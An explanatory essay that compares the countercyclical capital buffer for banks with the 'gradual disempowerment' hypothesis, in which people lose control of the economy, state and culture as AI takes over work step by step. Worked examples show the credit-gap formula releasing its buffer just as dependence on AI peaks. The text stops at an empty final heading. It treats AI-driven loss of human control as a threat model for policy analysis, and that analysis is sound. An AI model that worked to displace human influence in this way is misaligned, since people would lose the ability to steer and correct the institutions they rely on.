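# Countercyclical financial safeguards and one-way dependence on AI: which rules fit a trend that does not turn

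## Macroprudential policy and gradual disempowerment

Macroprudential policy is regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system, not of single firms. Most advanced economies took it up after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Its best-known tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, under which authorities make banks hold extra shareholders' money as risk builds up across the system and let them use it under stress. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps in adopting artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover.

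Macroprudential policy and gradual disempowerment both concern risk that grows while everything appears to go well and each step looks sensible to the person taking it. Bank regulators have a worked-out method for dealing with such risk, but it may not carry over to AI. They designed it for credit, which rises and falls, whereas the gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes a movement in one direction.

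### Systemic risk, over time and across institutions

The word "macroprudential" dates from the 1970s but stayed obscure until the turn of the century, when Andrew Crockett called on supervisors to watch the financial system as well as each bank in it. Crockett was then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* (2018), only the 2007–2009 crisis persuaded most policymakers, because weaknesses had spread through a system whose members looked stable individually.

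Macroprudential policymakers try to limit systemic risk. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the BIS and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, defines this as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services widely and seriously hurt the rest of the economy. Much of the harm from a bank's failure falls on people who never dealt with the bank, and the bank has no reason of its own to take that harm into account.

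The time dimension of systemic risk is how it builds up over the years. When house prices rise, a house becomes better security for a loan, fewer borrowers default, banks lend more, and the new lending pushes prices up further. When prices fall, forced sales and banks refusing to lend push them down further. Economists call this tendency to amplify both upswings and downswings procyclicality. In a 2010 lecture, *Implementing a macroprudential framework*, the BIS economist Claudio Borio argued that "the boom does not just precede the bust, it causes the bust." He added that the system looks strongest just when it is most vulnerable, because calm markets and cheap credit are signs that lenders are taking large risks. He recommended building up buffers in good times, when banks can do it cheaply, and drawing them down in bad times.

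The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is distributed across institutions at a given time. Twenty small banks that all hold the same kind of mortgage can fail together as surely as one large bank, and banks that lend to each other pass on their losses. Borio notes that the largest banks did not generate the turmoil in the American banking crisis of the Great Depression. The remedy is to set each institution's requirements by how much it adds to the risk of the whole system. Market prices help to show which bank contributes most to systemic risk, but they are misleading about how risk changes over time, because they make it look low in a boom.

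Dependence on AI, meaning the degree to which people and institutions can no longer do a task or make a decision acceptably without it, can be described along the same two lines. It can deepen year by year, and it can be concentrated, with many institutions relying on the same few systems. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, advise the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. They warn that a handful of AI providers can become single points of failure, and that good performance in good times leads people to trust AI too much. They mention complete human reliance on AI only as a possible future feature, one that might bring a loss of human control and "extreme societal dependency".

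### Capital, risk weights and buffers in one small bank

Bank capital is the owners' stake in a bank, equal to everything the bank owns minus everything it owes. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains that capital is a source of funding, like deposits, and that the bank lends it out rather than "setting it aside", as people often say. A bank must repay its depositors, but it can absorb a loss by writing down the shareholders' stake.

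An example bank has $200 of assets, funded by $188 of deposits and other borrowing and $12 of capital, all of it common shares and retained profits. Regulators multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight, which varies among assets, and the sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The weights below are some of the US weights listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

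| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $50 | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $100 | 50% | $50 |
| Business loans | $50 | 100% | $50 |
| Total | $200 | | $100 |

The bank has $100 of risk-weighted assets, so each dollar of capital counts as one percentage point, and its capital ratio is 12%. The international minimum for total capital is 8%, of which at least 4.5 points must be common equity, the kind that absorbs losses first. The capital conservation buffer adds another 2.5%. This bank has only common equity, so it uses $8 to meet the minimum and $2.50 for the buffer, which leaves $1.50.

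Now $3 of business loans go bad. Capital drops to $9, risk-weighted assets to $97, and the ratio to about 9.3%. The bank has used part of its buffer but is still above the minimum, so it can keep lending, though it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. Regulators attached those limits because many banks kept paying dividends and bonuses through heavy losses in the crisis, as Sonbul Iskender, Seal and Carvalho (2026) explain in *Prudential Capital Requirements for Banks*, an IMF manual. If the loss were $5, the ratio would fall to about 7.4%, below the minimum, and American regulators would restrict the bank's growth and demand a plan to restore its capital. A loss of more than $12 would leave the bank owing more than it owns.

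The $5 case shows why the whole system needs buffers. A bank at 7.4% can get back to 8% without raising new capital by not replacing $7.50 of business loans as they are repaid. This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank does it in the same year, firms lose credit, more of them fail, and banks take further losses. A buffer above the minimum lets banks absorb losses without cutting off borrowers.

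The conservation buffer stays at 2.5% in good times and bad; the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, called it a "static measure" in its *Opinion on the macroprudential rules in CRR/CRD* (2014). Authorities raise and lower the countercyclical buffer over the financial cycle. If they set it at 2.5% in a boom, the small bank would need $13 instead of $10.50. When they released it in the bust, the requirement would fall back to $10.50 as the losses arrived. Profits fill the buffer in good years and losses use it up in bad ones, so the arrangement works only because both occur.

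### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, named the hypothesis in January 2025. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human wishes tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need human work and thought to run, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people able and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than deliberate steering to keep the systems serving people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

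AI can take over work and judgement without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to a firm that lets software decide faster. Training an expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing time. Expectations also speed up the change, because people who foresee that AI will do a job stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

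Institutions need people less when AI can do their work. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of national output, and labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century. Most consumers have money because they work. If AI does the work, income stops flowing mainly to workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers want. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits loses less by neglecting its citizens' schooling and earnings, and a state with automated police need not fear that officers will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. That check weakens if AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves.

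Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct each other, because influence travels between them whether or not it helps people. The state could protect people whom the economy no longer pays, but companies that profit from AI can also use their money to shape laws and public opinion. Even well-meant corrections may only move the problem from the economy to politics. If governments tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income, citizens depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for its revenue. This leaves citizens with less bargaining power.

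In milder cases of this process, people may be richer than today but have little say. In the most extreme case, they cannot secure food, land or energy because AI systems use those resources more profitably, and Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is then plausible.

The argument is a chain of conditional claims, supported more by history and economic reasoning than by measurement. The hardest claim to judge is that institutions will serve people less once they need people less. The oil states support it, but Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on people that helped to build them. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. A recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), identifies uninterrupted technological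 progress as an assumption that such gradual scenarios share, sometimes without stating it. If progress stalled, the trend might level off well short of disempowerment.

Relying on AI is also different from losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference to AI as harmless in itself but disempowering when it leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. The easiest thing to measure is the delegation share, the fraction of tasks or decisions that people hand to AI. This share can be high while dependence on AI is low, as with an accountant who uses software daily but could still do the books by hand. Dependence, in turn, does not always mean disempowerment, so any rule that acts on the delegation share has to assume that delegation, dependence and disempowerment move roughly together.

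Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. The direct limits they list are compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They would give people more influence through faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. They also call for research, which barely exists as a field, on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines aligned with human values.

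*Gradual Disempowerment* states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of human influence, though it holds that intervening is still possible. According to the paper, limits on AI influence would serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind those that do not. The paper also lists the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised among the questions still to be researched. Its proposals therefore cover what to restrict in some detail, but give very little guidance on when a restriction should tighten or whether it should ever loosen.

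### Four shapes of a rising quantity

The answer depends on what kind of movement AI dependence is. Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

In a cycle, the rise causes the fall. Drivers discover a quick back road and tell their friends, and it gets so crowded that it is slower than the main road. Drivers then leave, and it becomes quick again. Credit behaves the same way, but does far more damage on the way down.

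A reversible trend follows an outside push and has no such built-in turn. If the push goes away, the quantity returns by the same path. A household takes more taxis when fares fall and goes back to the bus when fares rise again. If p is the push, such as how much cheaper AI is than a person for some task, and x is the delegation share, then x depends only on the current value of p.

Delegation, x, shows hysteresis, meaning that a temporary push can change its level even after the push is removed. It jumps up when p passes a high threshold and comes down only when p falls below a much lower one. Between the two thresholds, delegation can be either high or low at the same p, depending on its past. A canoe behaves similarly. It rights itself after a small lean, but if it leans too far it rolls over and floats stably upside down, and righting it takes a much harder push than the one that tipped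 it.

A cable tie is a strict ratchet. Pulling tightens it and nothing loosens it, so its tightness depends on the hardest pull it has had. Formally, x never falls, whatever p does afterwards. A cable tie can only be undone by cutting it, which destroys the mechanism. Many real ratchets are less strict and slowly slip back.

All four can look the same on the way up. Cecchetti and colleagues cite survey figures in which 8% of EU companies outside finance reported using some form of AI in 2023 and 13% in 2024. That rise fits the upswing of a fad as well as a ratchet. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", which describes a ratchet, but their interest in tipping points fits the canoe better. If dependence on AI is like a canoe, caution helps before the threshold, and a capsize can still be reversed with effort. If it is a strict ratchet, every step is permanent,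 so a late rule can only prevent further steps. Choosing between them requires evidence on whether dependence on AI can be reversed, and the answer may differ between a student's essay writing and a state's tax base.

The countercyclical buffer is designed for a cycle. Authorities need a boom that stands out from normal conditions so that they know when to raise the buffer, a bust in which banks can draw it down, and a recovery in which banks can refill it. A credit bust leads to that recovery almost automatically, because credit itself shrinks. Gradual disempowerment might include something like a crash. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. But the share of tasks done by AI keeps rising throughout the collapse, so nothing in the model lets people regain what they have lost.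 A rule to protect people from such a rise would have to work without a boom to show when to tighten or a bust to justify release.

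## How the countercyclical capital buffer is raised and released

To decide when to raise the countercyclical buffer, authorities measure how far credit has risen above its historical trend. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees international standards for banks, set out the method in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The guidance contains a formula that turns credit data into a suggested buffer rate. National authorities calculate and publish that rate, then decide for themselves what buffer banks must hold.

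### From credit data to a suggested rate

The calculation starts with the ratio of private credit to national output (GDP). An authority adds up everything that households and non-financial companies owe, whether to banks, foreign lenders or bond investors, and divides the total by GDP. The count is broad because a bust hurts banks even when other lenders financed the boom. A count of bank loans alone would also fall when lending moved from banks to other lenders, even if borrowers owed as much as before. Government debt is excluded because it tends to shrink in good times and grow in bad ones, which would obscure the credit cycle.

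Credit at 150% of GDP may be ordinary in a country with a large financial system and alarming in one where it stood at 100% ten years ago. The authority therefore estimates the ratio's long-run trend from the country's own history, with a statistical filter that gives recent years more weight and uses only data available at the time. The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus this trend. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

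The gap then determines the suggested rate, known as the buffer guide. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from a gap of 10 points. In between it rises in a straight line:

guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The small bank with $100 of risk-weighted assets and $12 of capital needed $10.50 before any countercyclical buffer. If its authority followed the guide exactly, the bank would need the following amounts.

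| Credit-to-GDP gap | Buffer guide | Capital the small bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points or less | 0% | $10.50 |
| 4 points | 0.625% | $11.13 |
| 6 points | 1.25% | $11.75 |
| 8 points | 1.875% | $12.38 |
| 10 points or more | 2.5% | $13.00 |

The Committee chose 2 and 10 points after testing thresholds against past banking crises. The same thresholds apply everywhere, which treats countries with little debt more leniently. A gap of 2 points is a 5% overshoot where the trend is 40% of GDP, but 1% where the trend is 200%.

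The Committee also tested other warning signs. House and share prices rose before crises too, but they usually fell back towards trend long before banks got into trouble, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer too early. Loan losses are low in both mild and strong expansions, so a rule based on low losses would have required a high buffer near the start of every upswing. Bank profits warned well of trouble in the United States and Britain before 2007, but poorly in most other cases. The credit gap performed best, since credit tended to rise smoothly and well above trend before the most serious crises.

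### Judgement and notice

Authorities may set a rate above or below the guide as long as they explain why. The Committee warned that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". One reason is that the ratio of credit to GDP can rise when nobody has borrowed more. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP, exactly on trend, when a recession cuts GDP by 4%. The ratio rises to about 156%, and the guide goes from zero to roughly 1.25%. An authority that followed the formula would then raise the buffer during a recession, as banks start losing money. The trend is also slow to reflect turning points. The Committee therefore tells authorities to check the guide against other evidence, such as asset prices, banks' funding costs, surveys of lending conditions and borrowers' ability to pay their debts.

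Authorities normally review the rate every quarter. They announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, whereas a cut takes effect immediately. The notice gives banks time to meet the higher requirement by keeping some of their profits. At a gap of 8 points the small bank would be 38 cents short, which it could easily cover from a year's profits. If it had to meet the requirement overnight, the quickest way would be to lend less.

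This notice delays increases in the buffer. Statistics arrive late, authorities take time to agree, and banks then have up to a year to comply, so if an authority spots a boom late, the higher rate may start after the boom has ended. The European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) 2022 *Review of the EU Macroprudential Framework for the Banking Sector* proposes a partial remedy. EU authorities can shorten the notice period only in exceptional circumstances, and the ESRB wants them to be free to choose six months without having to argue that circumstances are exceptional.

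### The primary aim is lending in a slump

The Basel Committee designed the countercyclical buffer mainly to make sure that banks as a group have enough capital to keep lending when stress follows a boom. The minimum requirement and the conservation buffer are meant to keep individual banks solvent. The countercyclical buffer is often described as a brake on credit booms, and it may slow them because extra capital makes loans more expensive, but the Committee called this "a positive side benefit, rather than the primary aim". Its current text, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), repeats that ranking.

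Evidence from Europe suggests that raising the buffer has only a small side benefit in restraining lending. Bedayo and Galán (2024), in *The impact of the countercyclical capital buffer on credit*, followed 170 banks in 25 EU countries from the end of 2013 to the end of 2020. When an authority announced an increase, loan growth fell by up to half a percentage point in the next quarter, but only at banks with little capital to spare. These banks then built up capital, and the effect on lending faded before the higher rate came into force. Banks with plenty of spare capital did not lend less. Authorities raised rates in small steps in those years, so a much larger increase might restrain lending more.

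A rule for AI copied from the countercyclical buffer would prepare people for a sudden loss of AI, much as the buffer prepares banks for losses, but it probably would not slow the growth of dependence by much.

### Why release has to be quick

Suppose the small bank faces a countercyclical buffer of 1.25% when $1.50 of its business loans go bad. Its capital falls from $12 to $10.50 and its risk-weighted assets fall from $100 to $98.50, so its capital ratio is about 10.7%. The requirement is 11.75%, so the bank is using part of its buffers and must limit dividends and bonuses. It could lift those limits by not replacing about $9 of business loans as they are repaid. If the authority instead cuts the countercyclical buffer to zero, the requirement drops to 10.5%, and the bank meets it without reducing its lending.

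In principle the bank could also have kept lending and accepted the limits, but authorities doubt that banks will do this, so they release the buffer. The countercyclical buffer is the only one in the Basel rules that authorities are explicitly meant to release, and once they do, a bank can use the capital without penalty.

A late release helps much less, because by then banks may already have cut their lending. Credit statistics are a poor signal for release, since credit growth can hold up for a while after trouble has started. The Committee recommends a gradual cut when risks fade quietly and a prompt one when stress arrives. Authorities can time a prompt cut to banks' published results, so that the requirement falls as losses use up capital, or act earlier on signs of stress in financial markets. They should also say how long they expect the lower rate to last, because a bank that uses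 its released capital to lend takes a risk if the requirement could return in six months.

Banks can also pay out released capital as dividends. The Basel rules do not generally restrict this, although a supervisor can forbid a payout it considers imprudent. In 2020 the ESRB recommended that banks suspend dividends and share buybacks. Because the recommendation covered the whole system, weak banks did not need to keep paying dividends to look healthy.

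### Why banks may leave released capital unused

Banks must meet several requirements with the same capital, and a release relaxes only some of them. It does not relax the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, ignores risk weights, and has an international minimum of 3%. A mortgage lender with $400 of assets might have only $100 of risk-weighted assets because its loans count as very safe. With a countercyclical buffer of 2.5%, it needs $13 of capital under the risk-weighted rules, and a full release lowers that to $10.50. But the leverage ratio still requires $12, so the bank can use only $1 of the $2.50 that the authority meant to free.

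EU banks must also hold a minimum amount of capital and debt that can absorb losses if they fail. The ESRB estimated that EU banks could use only about 29% of their combined buffers without breaching one of these parallel minimums. The share was 27% for the larger banks that calculate risk weights with their own models, and 67% for banks that use standard weights.

Even a bank that can use the capital may not want to. Investors may take a falling capital ratio as a sign of weakness and charge the bank more for funding. The bank does not know how large its losses will be, or how soon the authority will want the buffer refilled. In a slump, the customers most likely to repay may also have little reason to borrow.

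The timing of a release makes this harder. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the ESRB surveyed authorities in 30 European countries about the buffer for *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025). One authority observed that banks have little choice but to use released capital after large losses, but can keep it if the release comes early. Early release prevents a credit squeeze only if banks believe they will have time to rebuild their capital.

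### The releases of March 2020

Covid-19 was the first system-wide crisis in which authorities could release the buffer, and most had little to release. At the end of 2019, countercyclical buffers in the EU averaged 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 4.0% for all buffers combined. The euro area average was lower, at 0.1%, according to its banking supervisor, cited in GlobalCapital's *Banks question capital buffers after stressful year*. Eleven European countries had a rate above zero at the start of 2020, and only two of them had reached 2.5%, according to the ESRB.

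Some countries had low buffer rates because credit was subdued. The ESRB suspects that authorities in other countries relied too heavily on the credit-to-GDP gap, which had been far below zero for years, and did nothing while other risks grew.

At the start of the pandemic, euro area authorities freed about €140 billion of bank capital. Supervisors provided €120 billion of this by easing the requirements they set for individual banks. The remaining €20 billion came from macroprudential buffers. About €12 billion of that, less than a tenth of the total, came from the countercyclical buffer, which regulators had designed for release.

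The pandemic was also an unusual test because it did not grow out of a credit boom, and governments and central banks supported firms and households so heavily that banks had few losses to absorb. It can provide evidence on whether banks that fear losses lend more freely after a release, but not on how well the buffer copes with the heavy losses that follow a credit boom.

### What the releases did to lending

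Banks could already use the capital in their buffers, so releasing a buffer would make no difference if they were willing to draw on it. Mathur, Naylor and Rajan (2023), in *Useful, usable, and used?*, tested this with data on every new British mortgage in 2019 and 2020. They chose mortgages because government loan guarantees went mainly to companies, so changes in mortgage lending were more likely to reflect banks' own decisions.

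Banks with little spare capital before the pandemic became more cautious. They charged higher rates than their competitors, made smaller loans and tightened terms for risky borrowers. British banks increased their surplus over requirements by about 1.5 percentage points during 2020, although the authorities were urging them to treat their buffers as usable. The Bank of England's cut in the countercyclical buffer countered this caution. It gave more relief to banks with a larger share of their lending in Britain, and those banks kept their capital ratios steadier, charged less and made larger loans. The differences were greater in the price and size of loans than in their number.

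In a revised version of *Creditable capital*, Mathur and colleagues concluded that policies such as cutting the countercyclical buffer work best because they ease pressure from supervisors, rules and investors at the same time.

Bedayo and Galán found that releasing the buffer in the EU raised loan growth by up to 0.65 percentage points at the banks with the least room above their requirements, after allowing for government stimulus and the recommendations on dividends. The effect lasted about three quarters. Releasing the buffer helped lending more than the earlier increases had hurt it, which is what regulators would want from a tool meant mainly for bad times.

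Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig (2023), in *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply*, found that European banks subject to higher buffers lent less in the first quarter of 2020, and that the release removed this disadvantage from the second quarter. The average bank's lending rose by about 5.6 percentage points of its total assets, mostly in mortgages, and poorly capitalised banks gained most. This figure is much bigger than Bedayo and Galán's, but the two are not directly comparable because theirs is a rate of loan growth. Both studies also compare banks with one another, so if borrowers moved from banks with little relief to banks with more, the measured difference would widen even though total lending had not changed.

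Using confidential supervisory data and loan records from the euro area, Couaillier, Reghezza and colleagues found in *How to release capital requirements during a pandemic?* that banks lent more to firms only when capital relief was permanent or came through an established process with a long release period. This supports the Committee's advice to announce how long a release will last.

The effect of releasing the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is harder to isolate because central banks eased monetary policy at the same time. *The Combined Effect of CCyB Release and Monetary Policy Easing* uses an economic model and a comparison of countries, and concludes that the two policies together lowered bank lending rates by more than the sum of their separate effects. Releasing the buffer might therefore achieve less in a crisis where central banks have no room to ease, for example because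 inflation is high.

In these studies, releasing the buffer supported lending, and in those that compared banks by capital position, the effect was largest for banks with the least spare capital. The size of the effect is much less certain, and all the estimates come from a period when governments protected banks from most of their losses.

### Rebuilding the buffer in Denmark, Norway and Sweden

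Denmark, Norway and Sweden all had buffers to release in March 2020, and all three rebuilt them within about three years.

| Country | Before March 2020 | After the cut | Rebuilt to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1% | 0% | 2.5% by March 2023 |
| Norway | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5%, with the last step decided in early 2022 |
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% | 2% from mid-2023 |

Denmark rebuilt its buffer fastest once it began. When it released the buffer, its Systemic Risk Council said that it did not expect to recommend an increase before 2021, but might do so sooner if the economy recovered quickly. In June 2021 the council recommended a rate of 1% and signalled a further increase of one percentage point. The ECB and ESRB report that the rate rose from zero to 2.5% in three quarters, between September 2022 and March 2023. The large losses the council had feared did not occur, banks stayed profitable, and the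 council judged that cyclical risks were as high as before the pandemic. Denmark has since changed how it decides on a release, giving more weight to direct signs that banks are running short of lending capacity, such as low earnings, shrinking spare capital and loan losses.

Norway focused on being predictable. In March 2020 its central bank, Norges Bank, said it did not expect to advise an increase before the first quarter of 2021, and that no increase would normally take effect before the first quarter of 2022. It repeated this every quarter and said it would consider a further cut if losses began to restrict credit. At the end of 2020 it said it would advise an increase during 2021 and expected the rate to return to 2.5%. The rate then went back up in three half-point steps, each with the usual notice.

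Sweden's regulator raised the rate to 1% in the autumn of 2021 and to 2% in the summer of 2022, with the second increase taking effect a year later. It stopped at 2% because it now aims for that rate when risk is neither high nor low. It prefers to rebuild the buffer gradually, at a pace banks can afford from normal profits, because banks that expect a rapid refill will be reluctant to use it in the next crisis.

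All three rebuilt the buffer for reasons other than a new credit boom. Denmark and Norway both judged that the risks behind the original buffer had been there throughout, so they had lowered the requirement even though those risks had not fallen. They could do this because the emergency was temporary and banks earned enough afterwards to refill the buffer.

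## What the countercyclical rule does when the measured quantity only rises

The buffer guide compares credit with its trend, so the suggested rate depends on how quickly the trend follows a rise. In a boom that ends in a bust, the trend lags and a wide gap opens between the two. If the measured quantity rises and stays high, the trend catches up, the gap closes, and the guide falls to zero while the quantity is at its highest.

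### How the trend follows the data

Regulators compute the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a method that economists usually apply to business cycles. For a series y, such as credit as a percentage of GDP, the filter picks the trend τ that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum of (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ × sum of [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend's slope changes from one quarter to the next, which is the change in the square bracket. The smoothing parameter λ sets how heavily those changes in slope count. When λ is zero the trend equals the data, and as λ grows the trend approaches a straight line.

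Economists normally set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data. The Basel Committee recommended 400,000 because credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, and λ rises with the fourth power of cycle length (4⁴ × 1,600 = 409,600). Hamilton and Leff (2020), in *Measuring the Credit Gap*, consider this value hard to defend. By Hodrick and Prescott's reasoning, it implies that the trend bends by no more than about 0.008% in a quarter if the cycle moves by 5%. The trend is therefore almost a straight line, and Hamilton and Leff found that a straight-line trend predicted financial crises slightly better than the filter did.

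Authorities can use only the data available at the time, so they need a one-sided version of the filter. Each quarter an authority runs the calculation on the data so far, keeps only the last point of the resulting trend, and subtracts it from the latest value of y. The Bank of England (2026) still calculates its credit gap this way.

The last point of the trend is a weighted average of the data up to that date. *Mind the Basel gap* (Jylhä and Lof, 2022) tabulates the weights, which are about 5.5% for the latest quarter, 4% for the one ten quarters earlier and 2.6% for the one twenty quarters earlier. The weights reach roughly zero after about 13 years and then turn slightly negative, which tilts the trend in the direction the data have been moving. The average trails a series that has started to climb.

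Because of this lag, the gap behaves much like the change in the credit ratio over a fixed period. Jylhä and Lof compared the gap with the change over the previous 16 quarters in 43 countries and the euro area. The correlation averaged 0.91, and the two measures peaked and bottomed out together and predicted banking crises equally well. In practice, the gap mostly shows whether credit has risen quickly over the past four years, although people read it as showing whether credit is too high.

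The match holds for a series that wanders without returning to a fixed path but whose quarterly changes vary around a stable average, as credit ratios do in almost all of the countries. When Jylhä and Lof simulated series whose changes have no stable average, the correlation with the best-fitting change ranged from 0.35 to 0.94 in the middle 80% of runs. The spread of an accelerating technology may be closer to those simulated series than to credit, so it is safer to test how the rule handles rising dependence by putting a rising path through the filter itself.

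### A formula for the one-sided gap

With a long run of data, the one-sided filter reduces to a short formula. The derivation starts from a model that Quast (2022) uses for simulations in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*. In the model, y is a trend plus random noise, and the trend's slope shifts at random each quarter. The variance of those shifts is the variance of the noise divided by 400,000.

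1. Take the second difference of y, which is yₜ − 2yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂, or the change in its quarterly change. It consists of one small shift in the slope plus the second difference of the noise.
2. Write the same quantity in terms of e, the error in forecasting y one quarter ahead. Matching the variance and the correlations between quarters gives a second difference of eₜ − 1.9438eₜ₋₁ + 0.9453eₜ₋₂.
3. Split the forecast error into noise and news about the trend. Noise makes up 94.53% of its variance, so the best estimate of the current noise, which is the gap, is 0.9453eₜ.

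Combining the steps, with L standing for a lag of one quarter, gives

gap(t) = 0.9453 × (second difference of y) ÷ (1 − 1.9438L + 0.9453L²)

or, in a form that fits in a spreadsheet,

gap(t) = 1.9438 × gap(t−1) − 0.9453 × gap(t−2) + 0.9453 × (second difference of y)

The formula uses y only through its second difference, so the gap responds to changes in the pace of y and not to a high level or a steady rise. The effect of a change in pace builds for about seven years and then fades.

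### From 10% to 70% delegation

Suppose the delegation share has been 10% for decades, then rises by one point a quarter for 60 quarters and stays at 70%. This path is an illustration, not a forecast. The table applies the buffer guide to it, using the usual thresholds of 2 and 10 points and unrounded coefficients.

| Quarter | Delegation share | Trend | Gap (points) | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
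| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 10.3% | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 12.8% | 7.2 | 1.6% |
| 18 | 28% | 17.9% | 10.1 | 2.5% |
| 28 | 38% | 26.9% | 11.1 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 50% | 39.9% | 10.1 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 60% | 51.6% | 8.4 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 70% | 63.6% | 6.4 | 1.4% |
| 65 | 70% | 68.8% | 1.2 | 0% |
| 94 | 70% | 79.7% | −9.7 | 0% |

The rule works well at first. The guide turns positive in the third quarter and reaches its maximum in quarter 18, when people still do most of the work. The gap peaks in quarter 28 and then shrinks, although delegation keeps rising at the same pace. The guide starts to fall in quarter 41. It is a little over half its maximum when delegation stops rising, and zero five quarters later.

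An authority that followed the guide would therefore release the whole buffer when dependence was at its peak. If the buffer were a reserve of people who could still do the work unaided, institutions could let that reserve go when they could lose 70% of their tasks in an outage. Even if the rise never paused and delegation kept climbing by a point a quarter, the guide would still reach zero in quarter 87, with the share at 97%.

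After the rise ends, the trend keeps climbing past 70%, and eight and a half years later it is almost ten points above the actual share. If delegation then started to rise again by a point a quarter, the guide would stay at zero until the share reached 88%, whereas the first rise triggered the rule at 13%. By then the filter has built fifteen years of growth into its trend, and the share has to rise above that trend before the guide responds.

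The gap scales with the pace of the rise, so slow growth triggers little or no response. At one point a year, the gap never exceeds 2.8 points and the guide never exceeds 0.25%, a tenth of its maximum. Below about 0.7 points a year, the guide stays at zero. A society could go from 10% to 70% delegation over 86 years without triggering the rule, which is a problem for a safeguard against a process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes as many small steps.

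### Straight lines and accelerating curves

The example assumes decades of stable data before the rise, which few measures of AI use will have. If the record begins with the rise already under way, and the rise is a straight line, the gap is zero in every quarter, however steep the line is. The trend can match the data exactly without bending, so both sums in the filter's total are zero.

Waiting for a longer record does not solve this. Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises*, use a country's credit gap only after 15 years of quarterly data, because the trend is unreliable before that. The rise from 10% to 70% also takes 15 years, so an authority that started measuring when the rise began and followed the same practice would get its first usable gap as the rise ended.

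If the share's quarterly increase grows by a constant a points each quarter, the gap stays open and settles near 615a points after about two decades. Holding the guide at its maximum requires an a of about 0.016, so that a share rising by half a point this quarter would rise by 0.516 points the next. A share that started at 10% with no growth and accelerated at this rate would reach 100% in about 26 years.

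A share cannot pass 100%, so its growth must eventually stop accelerating. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few new users or uses remain. On such a curve, the rule tightens during the first half. In the second half, growth slows, so the gap falls after a delay, and the guide returns to zero as the curve flattens.

### Why regulators let the trend rise

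The credit gap's trend follows the data by design. Countries' financial systems tend to grow over the decades as more people can borrow, and under a fixed limit that growth would count as a permanent emergency. The gap is meant to filter out lasting changes in the level of credit and detect growth that is too fast to be sound.

Some worries about AI concern the speed of change. When a hospital hands over scheduling and record-keeping within two years, its staff may have no time to learn how the system fails, and the danger passes as they adapt. A gap between the measured quantity and its trend that fades after several years would suit this kind of risk fairly well. Gradual disempowerment is different, because in that argument people lose influence when institutions no longer need them, however slowly that happens. A state that replaced its tax-paying workers over 60 years would be as independent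 of them as one that did so in ten. The countercyclical rule can protect against rapid change, but it gives no lasting protection against the level the change reaches.

### Long booms in credit data

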